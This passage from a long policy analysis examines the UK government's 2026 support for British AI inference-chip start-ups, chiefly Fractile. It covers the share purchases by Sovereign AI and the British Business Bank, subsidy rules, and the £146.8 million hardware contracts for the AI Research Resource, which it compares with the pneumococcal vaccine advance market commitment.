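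Narayan kept the AI brief and began attending Cabinet, though not as a full Cabinet minister. Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Narayan works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Science and technology department | Cabinet Office |
| Sovereign AI | Science and technology department | Apparently the Cabinet Office, through Narayan |
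| British Business Bank | Business department | New business department |
| Security reviews of takeovers | Cabinet Office | New business department |

It is unclear which department now runs Sovereign AI, because the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists the transfer of AI strategy but not of the fund. The Cabinet Office has led the government's announcements of the fund's chip investments since July, which suggests it is now in charge. The business department put its name to the same announcements, so it has some part in the fund too.

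Reynolds's department now oversees both the bank that buys shares in companies like Fractile and the unit that reviews foreign takeovers on security grounds. This could help ministers spot a problem early. But Reynolds also wants foreign investment, which may make the department slower to recommend blocking a foreign buyer.

Critics thought Burnham had scattered the expertise that AI policy needed. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) questioned how much of the work Narayan would oversee day to day. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* also reported alarm among business leaders.

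The Lords leader, Angela Smith, replied in a statement for the government that technology was not a separate sector and belonged in every department. Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, said the old department also had problems, including low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress.

Delay was the most immediate risk. One consultant told Ball that he expected to get no work done with the government before September or October. Ministers had planned to award the £150 million for inference chips in the summer, but signed the contracts in December. The reorganisation may have contributed to the delay, though large technical purchases often run late.

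### From sovereignty to reindustrialisation

Kendall had argued for the plan mainly in terms of power and control. She called AI "the defining currency of economic and hard power" and wanted Britain to have more say over it. After July, ministers talked more about industry and regional growth. The August announcement about OLIX promised a "modern reindustrialisation of Britain" and "good growth in every postcode". When the state invested in Fractile, Reynolds said in the Cabinet Office announcement that the company was helping to put the government's reindustrialisation plans into action. In December Narayan spoke of jobs "from Newport to Northumberland".

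Fractile, a fabless chip designer, is an odd example of reindustrialisation. It will pay factories abroad to make its chips, and its British jobs are mostly for highly qualified engineers in London and Bristol. The planned site in Bristol, where staff will build chips into larger systems, is a better example. The compound semiconductor factories in South Wales are also better examples, but their products are different from Fractile's.

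The budget changed much less than the language. In December ministers were still working from the £1.1 billion plan, and said they had "delivered" more than £300 million of it. They also listed as an achievement over £140 million of contracts for chips that did not exist yet.

The new language makes it easier to call an investment a success. If Fractile employed hundreds of people in Bristol and sold all its chips to American data centres, ministers could reasonably say it had helped British industry, though it would have done little for Britain's own computing capability beyond keeping the skills in the country.

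### OLIX

Sovereign AI had bought shares in another inference-chip company, OLIX, before it invested in Fractile. James Dacombe, who had already started the neurotechnology company CoMind, founded OLIX in 2024. Like Fractile, it has offices in London and Bristol. OLIX raised $220 million in a Series A round early in 2026, the same amount Fractile raised in May. Sovereign AI invested in its next round, which OLIX announced at the end of July. The government described the size of the round only as "nine-figure" and said the company was worth more than $1 billion.

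OLIX plans a family of chips that each handle one part of running a model. The government gave no further detail, but reading a prompt and writing an answer put different demands on a chip, so OLIX may be designing separate chips for the two.

The government did not disclose how much it invested. Even if the round was only $100 million, Sovereign AI's usual maximum of £10 million would have been about 14% of it. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, said she left her first meeting with Dacombe convinced that he would be "one of the most important founders of his generation".

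By backing both companies, the state avoids guessing which design will work. Most chip start-ups fail to win many customers, so a fund with stakes in two has a better chance of owning part of a success. But OLIX and Fractile compete for the same scarce engineers and the same public orders.

Another reason private venture firms often avoid investing in direct rivals is that each company may worry about its secrets reaching the other. Kant spoke for Sovereign AI on both investments. The fund therefore needs strict rules on who sees each company's plans, especially since the state is also a customer of both.

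The government said that all the start-ups it supports are "firmly anchored in the UK", meaning that each has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff in Britain. Any one of these is enough, so a company could move most of its engineers abroad and still qualify if its founders stayed in London.

### The October Budget

John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, presented his first Budget on 28 October. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) puts the Budget's AI measures at more than £700 million and quotes Healey telling MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI". Most of the money was for protection against threats, including £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

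British AI companies and chip designers got a smaller share. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, lists three measures that together come to £138 million:

- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, to invest directly in British companies
- £60 million more for Sovereign AI's R&D Procurement Scheme
- £18 million for a new UK Advanced Chip Design Academy

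Only the academy is specifically for chips. It is probably the new investment in chip design in Edinburgh that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised. The procurement scheme pays start-ups to develop AI for public services, such as tools to cut hospital waiting lists, according to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. It could bring work to software companies but is unlikely to lead to many processor sales.

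The increase takes Sovereign AI's budget from £500 million to £560 million. Healey also widened its remit to "physical and industrial AI", which includes robots, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing, so chip companies will have to compete with robot makers for the extra money. If all £60 million went on shares, it would pay for six investments of the fund's usual maximum size.

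## November 2026: the state buys shares in Fractile

Two weeks after the Budget, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank bought shares in Fractile. The company had been negotiating the round since at least August, and by then it had largely settled the price with private investors.

### The August talks and the Anthropic agreement

On 19 August Bloomberg reported that Fractile was in advanced talks to raise about $600 million at a pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion. Dina (2026), summarising the report in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, wrote that some of that money was coming in at a lower valuation. Bloomberg's sources also said that Fractile had reached an initial agreement to sell roughly $250 million of chips to Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The chips would not be ready for use until 2027. Fractile wanted to expand the contract later,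 but the two companies had not decided how large it could become. Both declined to comment.

In November, the Financial Times reported only that Anthropic had expressed interest in becoming an early customer, according to Stanciuc. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. Both reports could be right if the "initial agreement" was a non-binding document that postponed the real contract until Fractile had working chips. The agreement may also have weakened since August.

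The difference matters because Dina attributes the jump in Fractile's valuation to the Anthropic deal. At $30,000 each, Nvidia's price for a top chip, $250 million would buy about 8,300 chips. Nvidia's data centre business takes in that much every five hours, but for Fractile it would be a first sale, to a customer with a huge amount of inference to run. An order that Anthropic could cancel would be worth much less, because Anthropic would be most likely to cancel if the chip were late or slow, which is also when Fractile would most need the money.

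Anthropic has other suppliers to choose from. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, pledged in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes.

### The round closes

On 11 November Fractile told Reuters that it had raised $720 million. The American venture firms Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint led the round. *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026) also lists as investors the asset manager BlackRock, the London venture firm Balderton and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. Google designs its own inference chips, so one of Fractile's new shareholders is linked to a competitor. Fractile raised more in this round than Graphcore did in its eight years as an independent company.

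A person involved in the deal told Reuters that it valued Fractile at $7 billion, and the government put the valuation at "over £5 billion". At the exchange rate Reuters used, $7 billion is £5.24 billion and $720 million is £539 million, so the two accounts agree. The trade site HedgeCo, in *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), describes the $7 billion as a post-money valuation. Adding $720 million to August's pre-money valuation gives $7.22 billion, which suggests the valuation barely changed between August and November.

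Goodwin wrote on LinkedIn that the money would help Fractile ship its chips sooner. The company aims to increase production in the second half of 2027, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C*. Much of the money will presumably go on manufacturing and on reserving foundry capacity and memory, since a design company with 300 staff and a wage bill of £45 million a year would need 12 years to spend £539 million on wages. The round also makes Fractile's plan to spend £100 million in Britain much more credible than it was in February, when the company had raised only about £30 million.

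### The reasons the government and the investors gave

The Cabinet Office published statements from two ministers and from the two investors, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank. Some of their reasons for the investment concern the security of Britain's supply of AI hardware, and others concern jobs and industry. The investors mainly discussed Fractile's chances of success.

The Cabinet Office wrote that the investment would reduce dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains", protect critical infrastructure and keep British data secure. Narayan said that backing companies like Fractile would give Britain the "sovereign capability" to shape AI's future. Buying shares does little directly to secure Britain's supply of chips, because the shares give the state no right to any chips and Fractile will depend on foreign factories. The security of British data depends mostly on who runs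 a data centre and where it is, so a British data centre full of Nvidia chips can also keep data in the country.

Both ministers mainly emphasised industry. Narayan complained that too much of the wealth created by British science had ended up elsewhere. Reynolds pointed to Fractile's planned expansion in Bristol and the jobs it would bring. Fractile had announced that expansion nine months earlier, so the new money did not prompt it, though it can make it more secure.

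Joséphine Kant of Sovereign AI said that Fractile could "compete with the very best globally". Kalisperas, speaking for the bank, said much the same and praised the company's engineers. Both gave the reasons an investor would give, but neither mentioned a return for taxpayers, which Kalisperas had named as one of the bank's aims in his March article for UK Private Capital.

A small shareholding serves the aim of a financial return best, because the state's shares gain value if Fractile grows, wherever the chips are made and whoever buys them. Ministers said least about this aim, perhaps because a profit on the shares is many years away and a new site in Bristol is easier to explain to voters.

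### How much of Fractile the state may own

The new investors together bought about 10.3% of Fractile, if $7 billion is the post-money valuation and everyone paid the same price. The share would be larger if some paid less, for example 11.7% if $100 million of the $720 million went in at half price. The state owns part of this stake, but neither public investor disclosed how much it paid.

In the days before the announcement, the Telegraph reported that Sovereign AI was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. That is hard to believe. Even £200 million would be 20 times the fund's usual maximum, 40% of the £500 million it was launched with, and 37% of the round. If the four lead investors had split the whole round equally, each would have put in about £135 million, so an investor with £200 million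 would almost certainly have been the largest, and ministers would have had every reason to mention it. The Telegraph's source may have confused the size of the round with the size of the fund's investment.

The figure is still too high if it includes the bank's money. With £10 million from Sovereign AI, the bank would have had to supply £190 million, nearly half of what it plans to invest directly in companies in a year.

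The British Business Bank sometimes exceeds its published limits. In June 2026 it committed £100 million to Oxford Quantum Circuits, a quantum computing company. Later that month it said it would normally invest at most £75 million in one company over time. It also put £40 million into the $160 million round of another quantum company, Quantum Motion. But it supplied at least a third of the money in both rounds, whereas Fractile had far more private money on offer.

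The table shows what different amounts would have bought at a valuation of £5.24 billion.

| Public money | Basis for the figure | Share of the round | Share of Fractile |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35 million | £10 million from Sovereign AI, and £25 million from the bank, as in Wayve | 6% | 0.7% |
| £50 million | £10 million from Sovereign AI, and £40 million from the bank, the top of its usual range for a first investment | 9% | 1.0% |
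| £80 million | £20 million from Sovereign AI, the higher of its two published limits, and £60 million from the bank | 15% | 1.5% |
| £110 million | £10 million from Sovereign AI, and £100 million from the bank, as in Oxford Quantum Circuits | 20% | 2.1% |
| £200 million | The lowest amount that fits the Telegraph's report | 37% | 3.8% |

The first four rows are more plausible than the others and would put the state's holding at roughly 0.7% to 2.1%. Fractile's filings at Companies House should eventually allow a better estimate.

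The state may also have an indirect interest in Fractile. On 23 November the bank bought a £43 million stake in Oxford Science Enterprises, which invests in companies that come out of Oxford University, according to Business Quarter's *British Business Bank acquires £43m Oxford stake* (2026). Oxford Science Enterprises co-led Fractile's seed round in 2024. If it has kept its Fractile shares, the bank now indirectly owns a small part of them.

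### Whether Fractile needed public money

There is a strong case that Fractile would have raised the money without the state. Private investors had put $220 million into the company in May, and the government cited that round as evidence that Britain could produce globally competitive AI infrastructure companies, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*. By August Fractile was close to raising another $600 million. The final investors include some of the world's largest asset managers, any of which could probably have covered the state's investment.

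Fractile is also a poor example of the shortage that the bank exists to fix. Kalisperas told Mullen that British companies lack capital from Series C onwards, and Fractile's round was a Series C. But the British Business Bank said in written evidence to a House of Lords committee that British companies that raised their first round in 2015 or 2016 had raised an average of £55 million in total by their sixth, compared with £120 million for American companies. Fractile raised almost ten times the British average in its Series C alone.

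The round grew by about $120 million (£90 million) between August and November, which is close to what the state plausibly invested. Fractile may have enlarged the round to make room for the state, in which case it has more cash than it would otherwise have had. But if private investors wanted more shares than Fractile was willing to sell, the state bought shares that one of them would have bought.

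The better argument for public money is that the money was British. In the same evidence, the bank said that companies with "material UK ownership" are more likely to stay in Britain, and that those with overseas investors are more likely to be sold or listed abroad. All four lead investors in Fractile's round are American, so the concern is reasonable. But the pattern does not prove that foreign ownership causes companies to leave. American investors may prefer companies that already plan to sell mainly to American customers and might have left anyway. A holding of 1% or 2% is also hardly material ownership.

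A small stake could still have some uses. Investors often receive regular accounts, so the state might find out earlier if Fractile was short of money or considering a sale, but this depends on a contract that nobody has published. Having the government as a shareholder might also reassure a customer who worries about relying on a start-up, though Fractile's $720 million in the bank would probably reassure them more.

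The bank also hopes its investments will attract British pension funds. The published lists of Fractile's investors include BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, both American, but no British pension fund. Any such effect would have to come in later funding rounds or at other companies.

Supporters could reply that a share purchase needs less justification than a grant. A grant of £80 million is gone once the company spends it, whereas shares bought at a fair price are worth what the state paid for them on the day of purchase, so even a modest benefit to the country would be enough to justify buying them. But the same money would pay for eight of Sovereign AI's largest usual investments, in young companies that might not find the money elsewhere. Fractile would very probably have raised enough without the state, so the case for the investment depends mainly on whether the shares turn out to be worth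 more than the state paid.

### Seven times May's price

Fractile's valuation rose from about $1 billion in May to $7 billion in November. The November figure includes $720 million of new cash, without which the company was worth $6.28 billion. The share price therefore rose five- to sixfold, depending on whether May's $1 billion already included the money raised then.

Sovereign AI had launched a month before the May round. At the $1.1 billion valuation that Hart reports for that round, £10 million would have bought about 1.2% of Fractile, compared with about 0.2% in November. This comparison relies on hindsight, and there is no evidence that Fractile offered the fund a place in May. But the fund's stated strength is investing early, and it bought its shares after most of the increase in Fractile's valuation.

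The Anthropic agreement is the main public evidence that Fractile's prospects had improved. At $250 million, it is a small fraction of the increase in Fractile's value, so investors must expect it to lead to much larger sales. They may also have seen unpublished test results. Or they may have been caught up in the enthusiasm for AI chips.

Suppose that investors who buy shares at a $7 billion valuation want to triple their money, and that the market values a successful chip company at ten times its annual sales. Fractile would need to be worth $21 billion and to sell $2.1 billion of chips a year, more than eight times the reported Anthropic agreement. Those sales would equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's current data centre sales, so the goal is not absurd. An investor who gave Fractile a one-in-three chance of reaching it, and expected the company to be worthless otherwise, would consider $7 billion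 a fair price. But one in three is optimistic for a company that has never put a chip into production. Fractile would probably also sell more shares before reaching that goal, which would reduce each existing investor's portion.

Investing alongside experienced private investors gives the state some protection against overpaying. Thrive, Lightspeed and Redpoint were not among the named investors in the May round, so they had no obvious reason to support a high price. Founders Fund did, because it had co-led that round and a higher price raises the reported value of the shares it already owned. Venture firms also expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few large successes, so they can be wrong about a company without having been careless. Graphcore's investors were wrong in this way when they valued the company, which was already selling chips, at $2.8 billion.

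If Fractile did badly, the state's loss would depend on the kind of shares it holds. Sovereign AI advertises that it matches the terms of private investors, so it probably received preferred shares. Fractile has raised about $980 million. If SoftBank or another buyer paid $600 million for the company, and all investors had an equal right to get their money back first, each would recover about 61% of their investment, or £49 million on a public investment of £80 million. Ordinary shares would return only about £7 million in the same sale. Later investors might also insist on being paid before the state.

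Taxpayers could absorb a total loss. The bank recently reported a gain of £144 million (Young, 2026, *British Business Bank puts UK scale-ups in 'fifth gear'*), and a £60 million loss on Fractile would equal about two fifths of that gain. The bank owns shares in more than 50 companies, so one failure would not be unusual. Sovereign AI has a smaller and newer portfolio, and a £20 million loss would equal about 4% of its budget. The political damage might exceed the financial damage, since ministers have presented Fractile as a national success before it has sold anything.

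### How subsidy rules treat the investment

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, public money given to a company counts as a subsidy only if it meets several conditions. One is that the company gets better terms than it could reasonably have expected on the market. Lawyers call this test the commercial market operator principle. For example, a loan at the normal rate of interest is not a subsidy, but a loan at half that rate probably is.

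When the state buys shares, the best comparison is with private investors in the same round. If they invested much of the money at the same time, at the same price and with the same rights, it is easy to argue that the state gave the company nothing special. Fractile's round fits well, since private investors supplied most of the money and led the negotiations. The argument would be weaker if the state had paid more than the others or accepted worse shares.

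The test also limits how far ministers can act on their own reasons for investing. They may choose Fractile because they want jobs in Bristol, but if they pay a higher price for its shares for that reason, they are giving it a subsidy, because a private investor would pay nothing extra for those jobs.

World Trade Organization rules use a similar comparison with the usual practice of private investors. Some outsiders use the word "subsidy" more loosely. Global Trade Alert's database of government measures that affect trade classifies the Oxford Quantum Circuits investment under subsidies, in an entry titled *British Business Bank commits GBP 100 million in direct equity support* (2026). This classification is not a legal finding.

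If the Fractile investment were a subsidy, the government would have to show that it met the principles in the Act, for example that it was proportionate and changed what the company did. Public bodies must also enter most subsidies above £100,000 in a public database, and a competitor can challenge a subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal. Investing on market terms avoids all of this, which is one reason the public does not know how much the state paid.

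This makes it awkward for ministers to defend the investment on both legal and policy grounds. Evidence that private investors would have offered Fractile the same deal weakens the case that Fractile needed the state's money. The two claims can both be true, however, because the state can pay a market price and still bring something other investors lack, such as a stronger interest in keeping the company in Britain.

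Buying the shares on market terms does not rule out a subsidy in the other help that Fractile receives. Private investors do not usually give away time on a national supercomputer or pay for visas, so the government has to assess that support separately. It also has to assess its purchases of a company's products, because paying more than a chip is worth can be a subsidy.

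## December 2026: the state orders chips from Fractile

On 6 December 2026, less than four weeks after the state bought shares in Fractile, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, announced that the government would also buy the company's hardware. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (an Oxford company that computes with light) had won contracts worth £146.8 million in total. Their machines will go into the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers that British researchers can use for free.

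The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade said the contracts would create more than 450 jobs in Britain, along with graduate schemes, apprenticeships and placements for students on T-levels (technical courses for 16- to 19-year-olds). That is about £326,000 of orders per job. The department did not say how the jobs would be divided between the companies or when they would be created. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026), officials expect the purchase to "support" the jobs, a looser term that can include jobs the companies would have created anyway. Some may be part of the Bristol expansion Fractile had already announced.

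The government has not published each company's share of the money, the delivery dates or the conditions for payment. If the three companies split the total equally, each would get about £49 million. That would be 9% of what Fractile raised in November and about a quarter of the chip order that Anthropic was reportedly discussing.

The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires a department to publish any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing it, though the department can remove commercially sensitive parts. If that rule applies here, the contracts should appear by about March 2027.

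### From £100 million to signed contracts

The scheme began in November 2025, when the UK government promised up to £100 million. The government's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* described it as help for start-ups that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment". Fractile had raised about $980 million by the time it won its contract, so that description no longer fitted the company.

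Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, admitted that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China, according to the Financial Times report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. She argued that the government was showing leadership in areas where Britain could be among the best in the world.

Kanishka Narayan explained the scheme to a House of Lords committee the day after the announcement. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth*, Narayan (2025) wrote that the government would buy chips for public supercomputers once a company had reached a performance benchmark. He did not say what the benchmark was, and ministers gave no figure when they expanded the scheme in June or announced the contracts in December. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Fractile has promised a chip far better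 than Nvidia's or one that merely works.

Ministers also changed how they described the companies they wanted to buy from. In November 2025 they spoke of British start-ups. When they raised the sum to £150 million in June 2026, *A decisive shift to power British AI* mentioned "innovative startups and British firms", and the government described an opportunity for AI hardware companies "including the strong pipeline of UK firms". Foreign companies may therefore have been able to bid. British law generally stops departments from excluding suppliers from countries whose trade agreements with Britain cover public purchasing, so reserving the money for British companies would have been hard. All three winners are British, but the government has not said how many companies bid or where the others came from.

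### How an advance market commitment works

A company won't spend heavily on a product if it doubts that anyone will buy it, and customers won't order a product that doesn't exist. An advance market commitment is meant to solve this problem by having a buyer promise in advance to buy the product, which gives the company a reason to spend money on it.

| Step | What usually happens | What is known about the British scheme |
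|---|---|---|
| Specification | The buyer sets the standard that the product must meet, and often the price | The scheme is for inference chips, with an unpublished benchmark |
| Competition | Companies bid for the money, or the buyer accepts any company that meets the standard | Three companies won |
| Promise | The buyer signs a binding contract | The contracts total £146.8 million |
| Delivery | The company finishes the product at its own expense and delivers it | The government wants the hardware running by early 2028 |
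| Test | The buyer or an outside body checks the product against the standard | The government has not named a tester |
| Payment | The buyer pays if the product passes | The government has not said whether it will pay anything in advance |

Under an advance market commitment, unlike under a grant, the state pays nothing if the chip fails, and the company bears the cost.

That protection depends on when the state pays. The Financial Times reported that the government had modelled the scheme on its purchases of COVID vaccines. Britain ordered the vaccines from several makers before the trials had finished, and paid some of the money up front with no right to recover it if a vaccine failed. Paying early made sense in a pandemic, when a delay of weeks meant more deaths. If the chip contracts also include early payments, taxpayers are bearing part of the risk that the chips don't work.

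The three contracts also leave only £3.2 million of the British scheme's £150 million, so a fourth company with a better chip in 2027 would have to compete for the £250 million that the government plans to spend on specialised chips later.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Pneumococcus was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries, and drug companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to give them a reason. Britain gave $485 million, the second-largest contribution after Italy's and about two and a half times the value of its chip contracts.

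The donors wanted enough capacity for 200 million doses a year. A company that joined had to promise a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a proportional share of the $1.5 billion fund, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The extra payment would last for about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply, after which the company had to keep selling at the lower price.

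Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then companies had developed three suitable vaccines, and health workers had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer had helped devise the idea, so he was not a neutral judge.

It is harder to say how much of this the commitment caused. GSK and Pfizer were already close to finishing their vaccines for rich countries when the donors made their promise, so the money probably did more to expand production than to speed up invention. The economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment, and found that use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison between two different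 products. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid two very profitable companies.

The vaccine donors also bought a right to further supplies at a capped price, which the British government has not mentioned in connection with its chips. If Fractile's chip succeeds, large AI companies may want all that Fractile can make. An option to buy more at an agreed price would then be worth a lot to Britain, and Fractile might have sold one cheaply before it had a working product.

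### Why chips are a harder case

The vaccine donors created a market where one had barely existed. Inference chips already have a market, because cloud companies and AI developers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI hardware. There are few such buyers, but any one of them could place a much larger order than the British government's. Fractile lacks proof that its chip works, and a public order is valuable mainly because it could provide some.

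Chips also go out of date much faster than vaccines. A good pneumococcal vaccine is still useful after ten years, whereas Nvidia releases a new design almost every year. Suppose the benchmark were twice the speed of the best GPU on sale when the companies signed, and GPUs improved by 50% a year. A chip that barely passed the test a year later would be only a third faster than the GPUs then on sale. The government could instead compare the new chip with the best GPU available on the day of delivery. But then Fractile could build the chip it had promised and still lose the sale because Nvidia had released a faster GPU, so the contract would give investors less confidence.

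The test is also harder to design than a vaccine trial. A trial can show how well a dose protects children, and the dose then works without programming. The speed of an inference chip depends on the model, the length of the text, the number of users and the quality of the software. A company that knew the test in advance could tune its software for one model and do badly on the rest. A fair test would therefore cover several models, including one the company had not seen, and would measure speed, cost and electricity use in the same run.

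### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource opened in July 2025. One of its users, the British company Astronomical AI, trained models on CT scans to help diagnose lung cancer and plan radiotherapy, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from DSIT, the former science and technology department.

It currently has two machines, Isambard-AI and the much smaller Dawn, which has about 1,000 GPUs. The government is adding a third, Zenith, in Cambridge, and a service that rents computing power from a cloud company. In the tender for that service, DSIT repeated a promise to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

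The chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will go into the new £750 million supercomputer. Engineers will add modules of specialised inference chips around a core of general-purpose ones, probably GPUs, and software will divide the work between them. The modules bought under the advance market commitment belong to the first phase, which is due to start running in early 2028 and will need up to 10 megawatts of electricity.

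That schedule is tight because Fractile plans to increase production in the second half of 2027, and a slip of six months would probably make it miss the date. The government also needs a site for the machine, and in August 2026 it was still collecting expressions of interest from research organisations that might host it. The notice inviting them gave the final choice to the science secretary, but Andy Burnham had just abolished that post. If the building or its power supply is late, working chips could sit in storage while newer ones come onto the market.

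The main benefit for researchers would be running large models more often. Many projects now depend on inference, for example when an AI agent works through a long series of experiments or a model writes thousands of possible solutions for a program to check. The present machines can do this too, but a GPU running inference is unavailable for training. Moving some inference to other chips would free GPUs for researchers who need them.

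They would also have to learn to use three unfamiliar kinds of hardware, and few will rewrite their code for a module that may disappear in the next upgrade. The easiest solution would be for the host's staff to run popular open models on the new chips and let researchers send questions to the models, much as Groq did for its customers. Researchers who change the inner workings of models would benefit less, because they need to program the hardware themselves.

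Walter Goodwin, Fractile's founder, said the order would give public bodies such as the AI Security Institute access to the most powerful AI processing in the world. The institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often by having a model attempt the same task many times, which takes a lot of inference. The strongest models belong to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and the institute usually tests them on servers that the developers control. It could run models whose weights anyone can download on the British chips without the developers' involvement. To run the other models on them, it would need the developers to hand over the weights and adapt the models to the chip.

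Security could also delay the institute's use of the machine. The government was willing to consider hosts that would not have all their security certificates until December 2028, months after the first phase is due to open. The institute may not want to run sensitive tests on the machine until the host has those certificates.

### Lumai and computing with light

Lumai came out of research at Oxford University. Its processor uses light to multiply and add. In a typical design of this kind, the brightness of each beam represents a number. The beam passes through a tiny cell, and the fraction of light the cell lets through represents one of the model's weights. The brightness of the light that comes out therefore represents the product of the two numbers. A lens gathers many beams onto one detector, which adds them by measuring their total brightness. Thousands of beams can cross the same space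 at once without wires.

Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) claims up to 50 times as much AI computing for the same energy. The company did not name the chip it used for comparison. Any optical processor also uses energy to turn electronic numbers into light and back, and small errors in brightness cause errors in the answer.

Computing with light does not remove the memory problem that Fractile is trying to solve, because the model's weights still have to be fetched from memory. Lumai's approach should therefore help more with reading a long prompt, where arithmetic is usually the limit, than with writing the answer. The government's machine could in principle use Lumai's servers to read prompts and Fractile's to write answers, but moving the intermediate results between them would take time, and neither company has announced such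 a plan.

The government has ordered Lumai's Iris servers. Tech.eu's *UK backs quantum computing with £140 million in push to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) describes the order as bringing optical computing into Britain's national AI infrastructure. Buying three different designs spreads the risk, but the government will have to support three sets of software, each for hardware worth a few tens of millions of pounds.

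### An order compared with shares

Buying shares in a company gives it money straight away to spend on whatever it needs, while an order brings in money later, and much of that goes on making the product. If Fractile's part of the order were £49 million and the hardware cost £25 million to make and install, Fractile would have £24 million left, probably in 2028. Selling £49 million of shares in November gave it the full amount at once, in exchange for about 0.9% of the company. A company that is short of cash would usually prefer to sell shares. It might borrow against a government contract, but a bank would worry about the chip failing the test.

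Fractile isn't short of cash, but an order can give it things that investors can't. Its engineers will have a fixed date and a definite standard to meet. They will also see how the chip behaves when hundreds of researchers use it for work that nobody at Fractile thought to try, and faults in the software will come to light before a larger customer finds them.

The order will do less for Fractile's credibility than ministers suggest, at least at first. Cloud companies know that the British government wants British chip companies to succeed, so a government contract is weak evidence of the chip's quality. Results from a public machine in daily use would be much more persuasive, particularly if the host published its speed, running costs and number of breakdowns. Graphcore already had chips in production when it asked for a public order in 2023, so the government could have tested them before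 buying any.

The order is probably more useful to Fractile than the state's investment. Private investors could easily have replaced the public money in November, but few customers will put an untried chip into a large working system. The order may matter even more to Lumai, which appears to have raised far less than the other two companies and has a less conventional technology to prove.

### Shareholder, customer and judge

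The state now owns shares in Fractile and OLIX, has ordered hardware from both, and will presumably decide whether that hardware passes. Ministers intended at least some of this overlap. Under the AI Hardware Plan, Sovereign AI was to help test new technologies and "build a pipeline" of them for public machines such as the AI Research Resource. Lumai also won a contract, although the government did not list it among Sovereign AI's investments, which suggests that a company could win without the state as a shareholder.

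The state's financial conflict of interest is small. If the state owns 1% of Fractile, and news that the chip had passed raised the company's value by 10%, or about £520 million, its shares would gain about £5 million. Paying £49 million for chips that did not work would cost the state nearly ten times as much, so a government that cared only about money would still want a strict test.

Political pressure is a bigger worry. Two days after announcing the contracts, the Cabinet Office listed them under "Buying British" and the share purchases under "Backing British", as achievements of its first six months of work on the plan. If Fractile delivers in 2028 and its chip reaches only 85% of the required speed, a private customer might refuse to pay or demand a discount. If the government did that, every other buyer would learn that the chip had fallen short, and ministers would have to explain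 why they had invested. They would be tempted to lower the standard quietly, and nobody outside would notice if it had never been public.

The government had planned to award the contracts in the summer, so officials were probably still working on them when Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank bought their shares in November. A contract makes a company more valuable. If the public investors knew that Fractile was about to win one, they had an advantage over any private investor who did not, though Fractile had good reason to tell all of them. Rival bidders might also wonder whether the government favoured companies it planned to buy shares in. There is no evidence that it did, and publishing the competition's scores would help settle this.

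The government could reduce these problems by having people who gain nothing from a pass run the test. The Scaling Inference Lab and the new demonstration machine in Durham have suitable equipment, but both exist partly to help British companies win customers. Engineers at the host site may be better judges, because they will have to keep the chips running and answer the researchers' complaints.

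## From 2027: how much computing capability the chip can give Britain

Ministers' first aim was for Britain to have its own AI hardware and depend less on overseas suppliers. Fractile plans to ship its first chips in 2027, and the government wants some of them running in a public supercomputer by early 2028. Whether that makes Britain more self-reliant depends on what has to be British: the machine's location, the organisation that controls it, the company that designs its chips or the factory that makes them.

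### Four meanings of domestic computing

A machine on British soil comes under British law, and no foreign government can switch it off by closing a border. But its location does not guarantee British control. An American cloud company chooses who may use its data centre in Britain, and the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data that the company stores abroad. If a chip is designed in Britain, a company here owns the plans and decides what the chip does, and if it is manufactured here, British factories could keep making it if foreign ones stopped.

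Isambard-AI is in Britain and under British control, but an American company designed its processors and a Taiwanese one made them. Using Fractile's chips in the AI Research Resource would add British design to British location and control. In an American data centre, only the chips' design would be British, and Fractile's reported first customer, Anthropic, is American.

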